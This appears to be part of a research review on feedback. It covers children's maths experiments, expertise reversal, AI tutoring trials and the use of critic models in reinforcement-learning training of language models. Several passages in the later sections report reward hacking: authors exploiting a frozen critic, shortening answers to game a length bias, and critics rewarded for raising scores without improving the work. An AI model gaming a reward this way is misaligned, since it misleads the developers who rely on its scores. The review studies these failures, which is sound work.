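The answer is 9, but many children add up every number and write 15 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to work out a total.

The researchers taught a random half of the children a correct method: add up one side, then count up from the number on the other side until the two matched. The other half spent the time on a different addition task. Every child then worked on 12 problems one-on-one with an experimenter. In each group, a random half heard after each problem whether their answer was right, and the rest heard nothing. All the children took a test soon afterwards.

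| Children | Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | Used a correct method in practice | 30% | 9% |
| Untaught | Score on the test | 50% | 18% |
| Taught | Used a correct method in practice | 77% | 90% |
| Taught | Score on the test | 62% | 81% |

Feedback raised the untaught children's test scores by 32 points and lowered the taught children's by 19. The average effect over all the children was not significant. Together, these changes narrowed the gap between taught and untaught children from 63 points to 12.

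The evidence that feedback helped the untaught children is strong, but the evidence that it harmed the taught children is weaker. The harm was found by comparing two groups of 26 and 27 children, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The taught children who received no feedback also did better on the first practice problem, before anyone had received feedback. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson report that this early difference was not significant and that adjusting for it changed the results little.

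The second experiment supports the finding of harm. The researchers taught the correct method to all 101 children, six of whom could not master it and dropped out. The rest received no feedback (average test score 83%), the correct answer after each problem (78%), or all the correct answers after the twelfth problem (71%). Many children had perfect scores, so the researchers compared the odds of a perfect score instead of the averages. The odds were about 70% lower with immediate feedback than with none, and almost 90% lower with delayed feedback. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson had expected the delay to remove the harm, but it did not.

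The reversal did not appear on every measure. In the first experiment, feedback had no effect on how well either group understood the equals sign and the structure of equations. In the second, scores on the same kind of questions were 53% without feedback, but 41% with immediate feedback and 40% with delayed feedback. The taught children used about as many different correct methods with feedback as without it, and in the second experiment they used a correct method about as often either way.

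These children had learned one method a few minutes earlier, so they were not experts who had no need of feedback. In two 2012 experiments by the same researchers and a colleague, feedback harmed children with moderate knowledge, most of whom had used a correct method on fewer than 40% of the problems beforehand, and the harm remained two weeks later. All four experiments, though, used the same kind of problem and tested young children who worked one-on-one with an adult. The other studies that Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson review mostly found that feedback stops helping more knowledgeable learners, not that it harms them. For example, statistics students with more prior knowledge did just as well without feedback as with it.

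### Why accurate feedback might do harm

The critics in earlier sections damaged good work mainly through false alarms, but the feedback in these experiments was accurate. The closest case to a false alarm was when a child used a correct method, made an arithmetic mistake and was told the answer was wrong. This happened on 6% of the problems in the first experiment, and excluding the children who experienced it more than once did not change the results. The net gain formula misses harm from accurate feedback because it counts damage only when a critic mistakenly flags sound work.

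The benefit to novices is easier to explain. Hearing that an answer was wrong prompted the untaught children to try something else, and some found a method that worked. Without feedback, nine of the 22 untaught children used the same wrong method on all nine main practice problems, which no child in the other three groups did.

Feedback also led the taught children to try more wrong methods. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest that these competed with the correct method on the test. This can't be the whole explanation, because the children who saw the answers only after finishing all 12 problems also learned less, even though their feedback came too late to affect how they practised.

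Two other explanations apply to both kinds of feedback. One is that feedback repeats what a taught child already knows, and processing it uses up working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is thinking about. The other is that a child who expects to do well may take a wrong answer personally, lose confidence in the new method and return to an old one. The researchers' measures supported neither explanation. Taught children did not find the task significantly harder with feedback, and their opinions of themselves were about the same with or without it. However, the measure of self-opinion was a weak test, because 82% of the children chose every positive description offered.

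The children were told only whether they were right or what the correct answer was, so their feedback was closer to a verifier's output than to a critique. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson think that richer feedback could help or hurt learners who already know something, because it gives them more to use but also more to process. Earlier studies had found both results.

### The expertise reversal effect

These experiments are an example of expertise reversal, in which help that benefits beginners becomes useless or harmful as they improve. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains this through cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory limits how much a person can learn at once. A worked solution saves a beginner from searching for each step. A more advanced student already has a way of solving the problem and must compare it with the worked solution,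 which takes effort and teaches little.

*A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, is the best summary of the evidence. It combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less support (d = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

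The average advanced learner with less support would outscore about two thirds of those with more. This is good evidence that too much help can hold people back, but less direct evidence about criticism, because the studies compare more support with less, and support includes things like worked examples and step-by-step instructions. A student with "less support" may still get feedback.

These studies also give no general threshold at which support becomes harmful. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson point out that researchers often split their participants at the median, so a student who counts as advanced in one study might be a beginner in another. A developer therefore can't use these studies to determine the pass rate at which a model should stop receiving critiques.

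The effect of explanations can also depend on what the test measures. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students read an introduction to statistics, and the researchers made some of them relative experts by adding examples and illustrations to the text. Explanations produced the reversal effect when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

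### Advice the learner can use

Besides the amount of help, it matters what the help is about. John Hattie and Helen Timperley distinguished four levels of feedback in 2007. These levels describe the feedback, not the ability of the person who receives it. Using the equation above, a teacher could comment on:

- the task ("15 is wrong")
- the process ("you added every number, but the two sides have to match")
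- self-regulation ("add up both sides to check before you go on")
- the self ("you're good at maths")

In their meta-analysis, Wisniewski and colleagues explain that learners can easily ignore or misunderstand feedback at the wrong level, and that praise for the person is the least effective kind. Most of the AI critiques in earlier sections are about the task or the process. Beginners may plausibly need comments on the task, while stronger learners may gain more from comments on how they check their work, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

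Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, offered a different way to match help to the learner. His zone of proximal development covers the tasks a person cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance. Help is unnecessary for easier tasks and not enough for harder ones. A child who can add but misreads the equals sign can solve the problem above after a hint. A child who cannot yet add needs to learn addition first.

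This is close to the reachability gap that Kim and colleagues described, in which the author cannot make the changes suggested in a critique. It also predicts that help will be most useful somewhere in the middle, as in the first illustrative table. But the idea is partly true by definition, because the zone consists of the tasks on which help works. To make a real prediction, a researcher would have to find the zone in advance, for instance by measuring what the learner can do with a different kind of help.

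### Do people who know more learn more?

If learners with some knowledge can use advice that beginners cannot, we might expect them to improve faster. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, a meta-analysis of 493 studies, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) tested whether prior knowledge predicts learning. People who knew more at the start also tended to know more at the end, with a correlation of 0.53. That would be true even if nobody had learned anything, so the researchers also looked at how much people improved.

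Prior knowledge hardly predicted normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieved. The average correlation over 69 studies was −0.06, not significantly different from zero. For gains in raw points, the correlation was −0.26, so learners who started lower appeared to improve more. In the 28 studies that allowed both calculations, the correlations were 0.00 for normalized gain and −0.28 for raw gain. The same learners therefore show a clear advantage for weak starters or none, depending on the measure of improvement, which is the problem from the first section in real data.

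Prior knowledge can still matter when the average correlation is near zero. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. They offer two explanations. Prior knowledge may help in some ways, such as making new material easier to understand, and hurt in others, such as making people stick to old methods, and the balance may differ between studies. Or learners may need a certain amount of knowledge to benefit from a lesson but gain little from having more. For example, a child needs to understand whole numbers to learn fractions, but being especially quick with whole numbers may not help.

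The threshold idea fits the *RefineBench* results. The smallest models made poor use of feedback, but among the stronger models, those with better first attempts did not reliably make more repairs.

Learners who knew more had larger normalized gains when instruction included written material (a correlation of 0.22), which seems relevant to critics because their feedback is usually text. Without written material, the correlation was −0.19, though this was not significantly different from zero. Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicts this difference, and they found it while exploring many features of the studies, so it may not replicate. Their analysis also covers learning of all kinds, so it can show whether knowledgeable people learn more, but not whether feedback adds more to their learning than to a beginner's.

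### Trials of AI feedback

Experiments that give people AI feedback come closer to the question, but few report results by starting level. The clearest exception is *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 783 professional tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to about 1,000 children aged roughly eight to twelve. A random half of the tutors could press a button during a lesson to get AI-suggested replies to a student's mistake, and could edit, send or ignore them.

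Students passed the short quiz at the end of the lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The effect was larger for weaker tutors. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, and from 61% to 68% for the least experienced tutors.

This pattern is unlikely to be an artefact. Regression to the mean can't explain it, because the trial had a control group at every rating level. It also isn't explained by higher-rated tutors having less room to improve, because the tool closed about 20% of the gap to a perfect pass rate for the lowest-rated tutors, compared with about 11% overall. The main uncertainty is whether the difference between levels is statistically significant, because Wang and colleagues report only tests that compare tutors with and without the tool at each level.

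The tool gave tutors a reply they could send unchanged, so a weak tutor did not have to work out how to act on the advice. Some tutors still found the suggestions "too smart" for their students and had to simplify them. The trial measured how well lessons went while the tool was available, but did not test whether tutors taught better once they lost it. Students' end-of-year scores showed no significant improvement, though most students had spent little time with tutors who had the tool.

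A trial on essay writing measured the immediate result separately from later learning. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on every first draft, and for a random half of the students they could see and edit AI-suggested comments. These students received longer feedback (an average of 286 words, compared with 157) and wrote better second drafts (d = 0.50). The difference was about 5 points out of 100 after adjusting for the first draft and other factors.

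On a later test of the same economic ideas, the two groups did equally well. Lu, Ju and colleagues suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea to make a lasting difference. The gain in the drafts may also be slightly overstated, because an AI scored them against the same list of requirements it had used to suggest comments, though its scores agreed with a human expert's judgement about 85% of the time. The control group also received human feedback, so the trial measures what AI suggestions add to human comments, not the effect of feedback compared with none. The main analyses did not test whether students with weak first drafts gained more than those with strong ones.

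Evidence from chess points the other way from the tutoring trial. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 players for more than five years on a website where anyone can have an AI analyse a finished game. The analysis is extremely accurate, and shows how good each move was and what the best one would have been. Players who used it appeared to improve, but once the study accounted for how motivated they were, the feedback had no average effect on learning. Stronger players used it more often and more productively, so the gap between strong and weak players grew.

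Even a nearly perfect critic may therefore teach people little, although the chess study was not a randomised trial and its result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of feedback from that of motivation. Differences between the studies could also explain why weak tutors gained most in one and strong players in the other. The tutoring tool supplied the words to use, and the researchers measured the result immediately. A chess player who learns that another move was better still has to work out why and remember the lesson in a different game. Yen and colleagues' results for models suggest the same difference.

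Whether people use the feedback also matters. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), giving learners the option to request AI feedback did not by itself improve their performance. Among learners with that option, those more likely to use it had higher predicted scores on the final test, though keen learners might have done better anyway.

Other trials vary the kind of feedback. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes one in which 269 trainee teachers received either feedback adapted to their answer or the same fixed text. The adapted feedback slightly improved how well they justified their decisions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) covers a much larger trial, in which an AI commented on more than 20,000 peer reviews for a machine learning conference. The AI checked each remark in a review and gave feedback only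 on those with one of several common problems. This design avoids unnecessary feedback on good work, and no one has to decide which reviewers are strong.

### What could carry over to models

People and models both have less room to improve when their work is already good, and both need enough ability to act on advice. A model that cannot do a calculation gains little from hearing that the calculation is wrong, just as a child who cannot add gains little from a hint about the equals sign.

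Feedback is less certain to make a weak model abandon a method that doesn't work. The untaught children tried something new when told they were wrong, but Verma found that small models often repeat themselves. The children's 32-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much a weak model would gain from a verdict. The model might also need to try again with no record of its earlier attempt.

Cognitive load theory describes how redundant feedback can crowd other thoughts out of a person's limited working memory. This should not happen to a model, because the critique stays in its input while it works. Redundant feedback might still harm strong models, because models sometimes copy text from their input, including failed commands, and a needless critique of sound work may prompt a needless change. However, the experiments with children are not evidence that redundant feedback harms strong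 models.

The same caution applies to self-esteem, because the findings on critics can be explained without assuming that models feel threatened by criticism. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested gave up sound work when someone blamed them for a problem, but training that made them too ready to comply is a simpler explanation than a loss of confidence. Motivation, which mattered so much among the chess players, is also mostly irrelevant because a developer usually decides when a model gets a critique. It could matter in a different form for agents that choose when to ask for a review.

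Studies of human learners and studies of AI critics differ most in what they measure. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson gave children feedback on one set of problems and tested them on another. Most studies of AI critics measure whether the next draft of the same piece is better. An ordinary revision doesn't change the model, so it starts the next task with no memory of the advice. Better drafts and learning can diverge widely, as in the economics trial, where drafts improved without any extra learning. Expertise reversal therefore does not predict that a critique will worsen a strong model's next draft. If it applies to models at all, it should appear in training, where critiques can change how a model works even without them.

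To look for it, researchers would have to train weak and strong authors with and without critiques, then test them all on new tasks with no critic. Kim and colleagues tested their author without a critic after training, but only with one starting model, Qwen3-8B. Researchers could copy the design of another trial in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, which had 257 programming students. The experimental group received AI feedback on their errors only during the first half of each module, so that the researchers could test whether the effects lasted. Developers who gradually remove help during a model's training could run the same check at each stage.

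## Why does a fixed critic become less useful as a model is trained?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. The score doesn't show what went wrong. GRPO scores attempts at the same task against each other, so a task on which every attempt fails has no effect on the model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters tried 5,584 maths problems eight times each and failed all eight attempts on 823 of them.

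A critic adds a step to this loop. The author makes an attempt, the critic comments on it, the author tries again with the critique, and the second attempt earns the reward. If a critique turns a failure into a success, the author can learn from it. But once the author has learned to avoid that mistake, it no longer needs the critique, and the critic may be worse at finding the mistakes that remain. A critic that stays fixed while the author improves is called a stale critic.

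### Why the remaining mistakes change

Training may remove some kinds of mistake faster than others. A shopping agent might soon learn to use the website but still buy items that are almost right. If those purchases are harder to spot than website errors, the critic will catch a smaller share of the remaining failures, even though it is no worse at spotting either kind. Detection similarly falls when a strong author fails only hard tasks.

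Some mistakes also appear only after training has removed earlier ones. For example, a shopping agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the wrong size.

*No More Stale Feedback* looks for this change in four environments: WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), SciWorld (simulated science experiments) and DeepSearch (questions that require several searches). The researchers took three neighbouring saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter agent from each of the early, middle and late phases of training. They ran every copy on the same test tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short diagnosis of each failure. They then used another model to convert each diagnosis into a list of numbers, and t-SNE to plot the diagnoses on a flat map with similar ones close together.

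On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures formed fairly tight clusters that moved a long way between the early and late phases. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the failures were more scattered and the phases overlapped, so some mistakes persisted, but the densest areas still moved. In the attempts the researchers read, early agents often struggled with basic interaction, while later ones planned poorly or made subtle errors over many steps.

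These maps are weak evidence about the size of the change, because t-SNE distorts distances and the comparison has no numerical measure. The late agent also failed a different set of tasks from the early one, so the maps don't show that it made new mistakes on the same tasks. This distinction hardly matters for a critic, which has to review a different mix of failures either way.

In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to plan trips using search tools. Before training, it never delivered a plan. After 500 training steps, it delivered one 99.5% of the time, but only 39.9% of its plans met every requirement. Almost all of its remaining failures were therefore complete plans that broke at least one requirement.

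The mistakes that remain after training are not always the subtler ones. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify failed attempts during training and found that planning and strategy errors fell more than slips such as wrong calculations. A critic that is good at checking arithmetic might become more useful to such a model. Sometimes the mix of errors hardly changes. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning had little effect on the pattern of errors in a model that had not first learned the component skills separately. In models that had, it moved the first error from early in the chain of reasoning to about 72% of the way through.

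### Training the critic along with the author

The method in *No More Stale Feedback*, called ECHO, updates the critic whenever it updates the author. Both start as copies of the same model. Each round has five steps:

1. The author attempts a task, and an outside scorer gives the attempt a score from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques, each with no more than two suggestions.
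3. The author starts the task again eight times, each time with a different critique added to the instructions.
4. The scorer scores the eight new attempts.
5. GRPO updates both models. The author learns from the new attempts that scored above the average of the eight, and the critic learns from the critiques that led to them.

In the third step, the author sees the critique but not its own failed attempt. This should reduce the anchoring that Verma found in models that could see their failed programs.

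The critic's advice became more specific as training went on. Another model classified 62% of its early critiques on WebShop as general guidance and 13% as pointing to a precise error. By the late phase, the figures were 9% and 42%. SciWorld showed a similar change. The author also got better at using advice. The share of new attempts that addressed the problem named in the critique rose from about 75% to 95% on WebShop and to 90% on SciWorld.

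The critic became more useful as the author improved. Late in training on WebShop, second attempts gained 7.54 points with a critique and 0.23 without one, so the critique added 7.31 points, up from 5.73 early in training. On SciWorld, the added benefit rose from 2.50 to 3.44 points. A critic can therefore keep helping a strong author, at least when it is trained alongside that author and is given the score of the work it reviews.

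### What happened when the critic stayed fixed

The researchers then repeated the training with a frozen critic and changed nothing else. The table compares the results with those of ordinary GRPO, which used no critiques.

| Author | Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No critiques | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| 4B | Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
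| 4B | Critic trained with author | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| 7B | No critiques | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| 7B | Frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| 7B | Critic trained with author | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered the final score in all eight cases. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic was worse than no critic on ALFWorld and SciWorld but better on WebShop and DeepSearch. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it was worse only on SciWorld, by about nine points. On average, both models scored about one point lower when trained with a frozen critic than when trained with no critiques, and SciWorld accounts for all of that loss.

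*No More Stale Feedback* argues that in complex environments a stale critic more often gives redundant or irrelevant advice, which the author model then follows too closely. Staleness is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison does not isolate it, because a critic frozen throughout training also never learns to criticise in that environment. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.50 on SciWorld before training, so a critic built on it may have given poor advice from the start.

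The training curves help separate the two explanations. On WebShop, the author with the frozen critic did well early on, then improved more slowly and fell behind. We would expect this pattern if the critic was useful at first and became less useful as the author changed. A direct test would be to freeze a critic after it has learned the environment, then measure how much its critiques help authors from each later phase of training.

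### A reward for improving work that is already good

The simplest reward for a critic is the score after its critique minus the score before. A critique that raises a score from 0.10 to 0.15 then gets the same reward as one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. The second improvement is usually harder to achieve, because the critic has to find a small flaw in work that is mostly right. The best possible critique of an attempt that scored 0.95 also gets a reward of only 0.05, while a bad one can lose far more. If a critic can get reward more easily on poor attempts, it has little incentive to learn to critique nearly finished ones.

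ECHO therefore gives each small improvement a weight that grows as the score approaches 1. At score s the weight is 1/(1 − s + k), where k is a small constant, set at 0.1, that keeps the weight finite at a perfect score. Adding up the weights from the first score, s0, to the second, s1, means taking an integral, which gives

reward = ln((1 − s0 + k) / (1 − s1 + k))

Going from 0.10 to 0.15 now earns ln(1.00/0.95), or 0.05. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.29, more than five times as much. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 loses the same 0.29. Two small improvements earn the same total as one large improvement over the same range, so the critic gains nothing by spreading its advice over several rounds.

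GRPO weakens part of this argument. It compares each critique only with the other seven critiques of the same attempt, and all eight share the same s0. When GRPO subtracts the group's average, the part of the reward that depends on s0 cancels out. The rewards of 0.29 and 0.05 come from different attempts, so training never compares them directly.

The logarithm still changes how critiques of the same attempt compare. Suppose an attempt scores 0.5, one critique raises it to 0.9 and another raises it to 1.0. With simple subtraction, the first critique earns 80% as much as the second. With the logarithm it earns 61% as much, which gives the critic a stronger incentive to offer advice that leads to a full score. Where an attempt can only pass or fail, as on ALFWorld, both formulas rank the critiques the same way.

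The researchers tested simple subtraction on the two environments that give partial scores. On WebShop, the final score fell from 90.03 to 86.69 for the smaller model and from 89.97 to 86.78 for the larger one. On SciWorld, it fell from 82.88 to 78.55 for the smaller model and from 85.63 to 83.65 for the larger one. The smaller model did slightly worse on SciWorld with simple subtraction than with no critiques, even though its critic was training alongside it.

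*No More Stale Feedback* reports that the new reward matters more on WebShop, where scores get closer to the maximum. That is true of the larger model, but the smaller one lost more on SciWorld without the reward. The reward clearly helped in these runs, but the explanation is less certain.

### Retraining the critic on fresh attempts

ECHO's critic reads an attempt only after it is finished. In *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent can ask for feedback partway through, before an early mistake has spoiled the rest of the search. The same model then switches to the role of critic, reads the search so far, suggests a correction and resumes searching.

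The model first learned this routine from about 17,000 examples based on its own failures. A stronger model found where each search had gone wrong, wrote the feedback and continued from there. Liu and colleagues kept the examples that ended in a correct answer. They then trained the agent and the critic in turn. In each cycle, 100 steps of reinforcement learning taught the agent when to ask for feedback and how to use it. They then paired recent successful and failed searches on the same question that had gone similarly up to the request for feedback, and trained the critic to prefer the feedback from the successful search. They ran this cycle five times, so the critic always learned from recent mistakes.

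To see how much each role contributed, they also trained the roles separately and tested them on questions that require combining several facts. The score is the average of two measures of how well an answer matches the correct one.

| Training after the first stage | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Critic only | 71.3 |
| Agent only, with a fixed critic | 83.6 (peak 84.2) |
| Both in turn | 86.6 |

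The agent improved a great deal even with a fixed critic. Updating the critic as well added three points to the final score.

Liu and colleagues then paired agents and critics from different rounds. From the third round to the fifth, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. This is better evidence of staleness than the frozen-critic runs in *No More Stale Feedback*, because if newer critics were simply better, they should have helped every agent more. However, each agent had practised with feedback from that period, so it may have adapted to the critic's style instead of the critic adapting to the agent's mistakes.

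The benefit of retraining also depended on how often the critic was retrained. On average over seven sets of questions, the model's answers were exactly correct 52.5% of the time when the critic was retrained every 100 steps, 49.7% when it was retrained every 50 steps, and 49.9% when it was retrained every 250. The same method reached 51.9% without the separate critic training, so two of the three schedules were worse than leaving that training out. Liu and colleagues chose the best schedule using the same questions on which they report their main results, so the 0.6-point advantage of retraining may be partly luck.

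Kim and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit of 0.76 points from alternating between critic and author in their writing experiments.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Many critics used in training only give a score, often by checking an answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). As the model being trained improves, these critics have to rank answers that are all good, and ranking mistakes do the most damage among good answers.

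Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the author close to its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the critic's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the scores of the original answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a strong penalty (β = 1), 15% of the trained author's answers come from what was originally the top tenth and 38% come from the bottom half. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), 63% come from the top tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half. A critic that misjudges poor answers then does almost no harm, because the author no longer writes them. One that misjudges the best answers determines most of what the author learns.

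Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the task alone. They measured how often a rubric gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in a direct comparison. This happened for 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because ties counted as wrong. A tie is less harmful than a wrong ranking, but it gives the model that wrote the answers nothing to learn from.

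The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that told them apart. After four such pairs, agreement rose to 49.2% on the strong answers and 68.9% on the weak ones. Training with the new rubrics also raised the share of comparisons won against a stronger model on medical questions, from 21.7% to 31.4%. In longer runs, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with rubrics based on a varied set of excellent answers kept improving for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the results show how well a rubric captures one model's preferences, not people's.

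A fixed rubric can also become less informative as answers improve. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates them, so it gives GRPO no training signal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when a strict rubric gives every answer a low score. *EvoRubrics* therefore suggests that a fixed rubric is most informative partway through training.

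*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced only the criteria that every current answer had met. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts raised its average score from 63.66 to 71.98 with fixed rubrics and to 75.80 with updated ones. As in *CAFE*, the fixed critic provided most of the improvement. New criteria that penalised flaws seen in the current scripts worked better than criteria that rewarded desirable qualities (75.80 against 73.96). Two other update methods, adapted from earlier work, did worse than fixed rubrics. An update can discard a criterion that still separates good scripts from bad ones.

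Testing a critic before training may not reveal this problem. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, but late in training it gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters still gave varied scores and trained a better model. The researchers examined these scores in only eight groups of four answers.

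### Fixed critics that stayed accurate

Some fixed critics remain useful throughout training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model would solve a maths problem, then froze it and used its verdicts as the only reward for training the model. Over 310 training steps, the critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones did not change significantly. The model averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a model trained with the correct answers.

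This was a mild test, because the author started at 40.0%, which left it little room to outgrow its critic. The critic had also trained on the work of a slightly later version of the same author. The critic's accuracy also depended on safeguards. Its raw scores favoured short answers, and an author rewarded with those scores shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues corrected for length and reduced the score to pass or fail, which left the author much less to exploit.

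Agnihotri and Kapoor trained an author model using a frozen judge of about 27 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. The author's score on a maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it was trained with the correct answers. For all 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the author's true accuracy. The judge was about 15 times the size of the author, which may be why it could still assess the author's answers as the author improved. When they trained only on problems the author usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time.

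In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen critic with 35 billion parameters was the only source of reward for an author of the same size, and the author generally kept improving on two machine learning tasks. So a fixed critic can be useful for a while without being much larger than its author.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result. On the Game24 puzzle, the author model learned to exploit a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, however good the critic was at the start. Updating the critic on the author model's work prevented this. The method sends the training signal directly through the critic, which probably makes the critic's weaknesses easier to exploit than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

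Exploitation and staleness are different problems. An author can exploit a critic only if the critic's own score is the reward. In ECHO, an outside scorer sets the reward, so the author gains nothing by fooling the critic, and a frozen critic does harm only by giving bad advice. The critics that stayed accurate gave only scores or verdicts. A verdict can remain correct long after written advice has become redundant, so these results don't show that a fixed critic's written critiques would stay useful as long.

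A fixed critic is also likely to become less useful for a more general reason when the author changes a lot. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model is trained to predict human ratings of the answers it has seen. If it can't represent human judgement perfectly, the best fit for an early author's answers is generally not the best fit for a later author's. More ratings of the early answers won't fix this, just as more measurements of one part of a curve won't make a straight line fit the rest of it.

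### The cost of keeping a critic up to date

ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO without critiques, depending on the environment. Most of the extra time went into the second attempts, because the model doing the task had to process longer inputs. Training a separate critic also takes extra memory. *CAFE* avoids this by using one model for both roles, but updating the model as a critic also changes how it does the task, so Liu and colleagues kept those updates small.

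Both methods need a reliable measure of success. ECHO's critic is given the official score and instructed not to question it. *CAFE* requires data on which searches ended in a correct answer. If the measure is wrong, the critic may learn to give advice that raises the score without improving the work, and the author will learn to follow it. The risk is greatest for work such as essays and research reports, where a model usually has to supply the score. That model can also become less useful during training, for the same reasons as the critic.

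The models whose work was reviewed in these co-training experiments all had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and most started out very poor at their tasks. The 4-billion-parameter agent in *No More Stale Feedback* improved its WebShop score from 6.12 to 90.03. A frontier model that improves by a few points in a training run might make much the same mistakes at the end as at the beginning, in which case a fixed critic would lose less of its value.

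## How should critiques and training tasks be matched to a model's level?

A developer who trains an author with a critic must decide which tasks to train on, which attempts the critic should comment on, and how much each critique should reveal. These choices all depend on how often the author already succeeds, because of how GRPO works.

### Tasks the author sometimes solves

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. An author graded right or wrong therefore learns only from mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers.

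In eight attempts, an author that solves a task with probability p gets all of them right with probability p^8 and all of them wrong with probability (1 − p)^8, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Chance of solving the task (p) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

Here p is the pass rate on a single task. An author that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has an average pass rate of 50% but never produces a mixed group.

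*Learning on the Job* (2025) derives that the expected size of the advantages is also largest at a success rate of 50%, but the peak is broad. A formula proved in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) implies that the total size of the advantages in a group with one right answer out of eight is about two thirds of that in a group with four. A task the author model rarely solves is therefore still useful, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

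Many training tasks are too easy or too hard for the model being trained. When Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, try 37,970 maths problems eight times each, it got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. Koyluoglu's method sorts the problems into nine bins by how many right answers the model gave before training. During training, it tracks the mix of right and wrong answers in each bin and picks mostly from the bins with the most mixed results. It occasionally returns to neglected bins in case the model has improved.

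Training raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.6% with randomly chosen problems and to 42.9% with this method. The difference is small, but Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method in ten set-ups, so better settings are unlikely to explain it. Choosing problems once, before training, gave half to two thirds of the benefit. DAPO, another common method, makes the attempts first, then discards groups that are all right or all wrong. It reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many attempts.

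A mixed group guarantees that the author learns something, but not necessarily what it most needs to learn. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems and compared several ways of choosing the problems, averaging the scores over three runs.

| Training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
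| Only problems the model currently solves 3 to 5 times in 8 | 64.5% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% |
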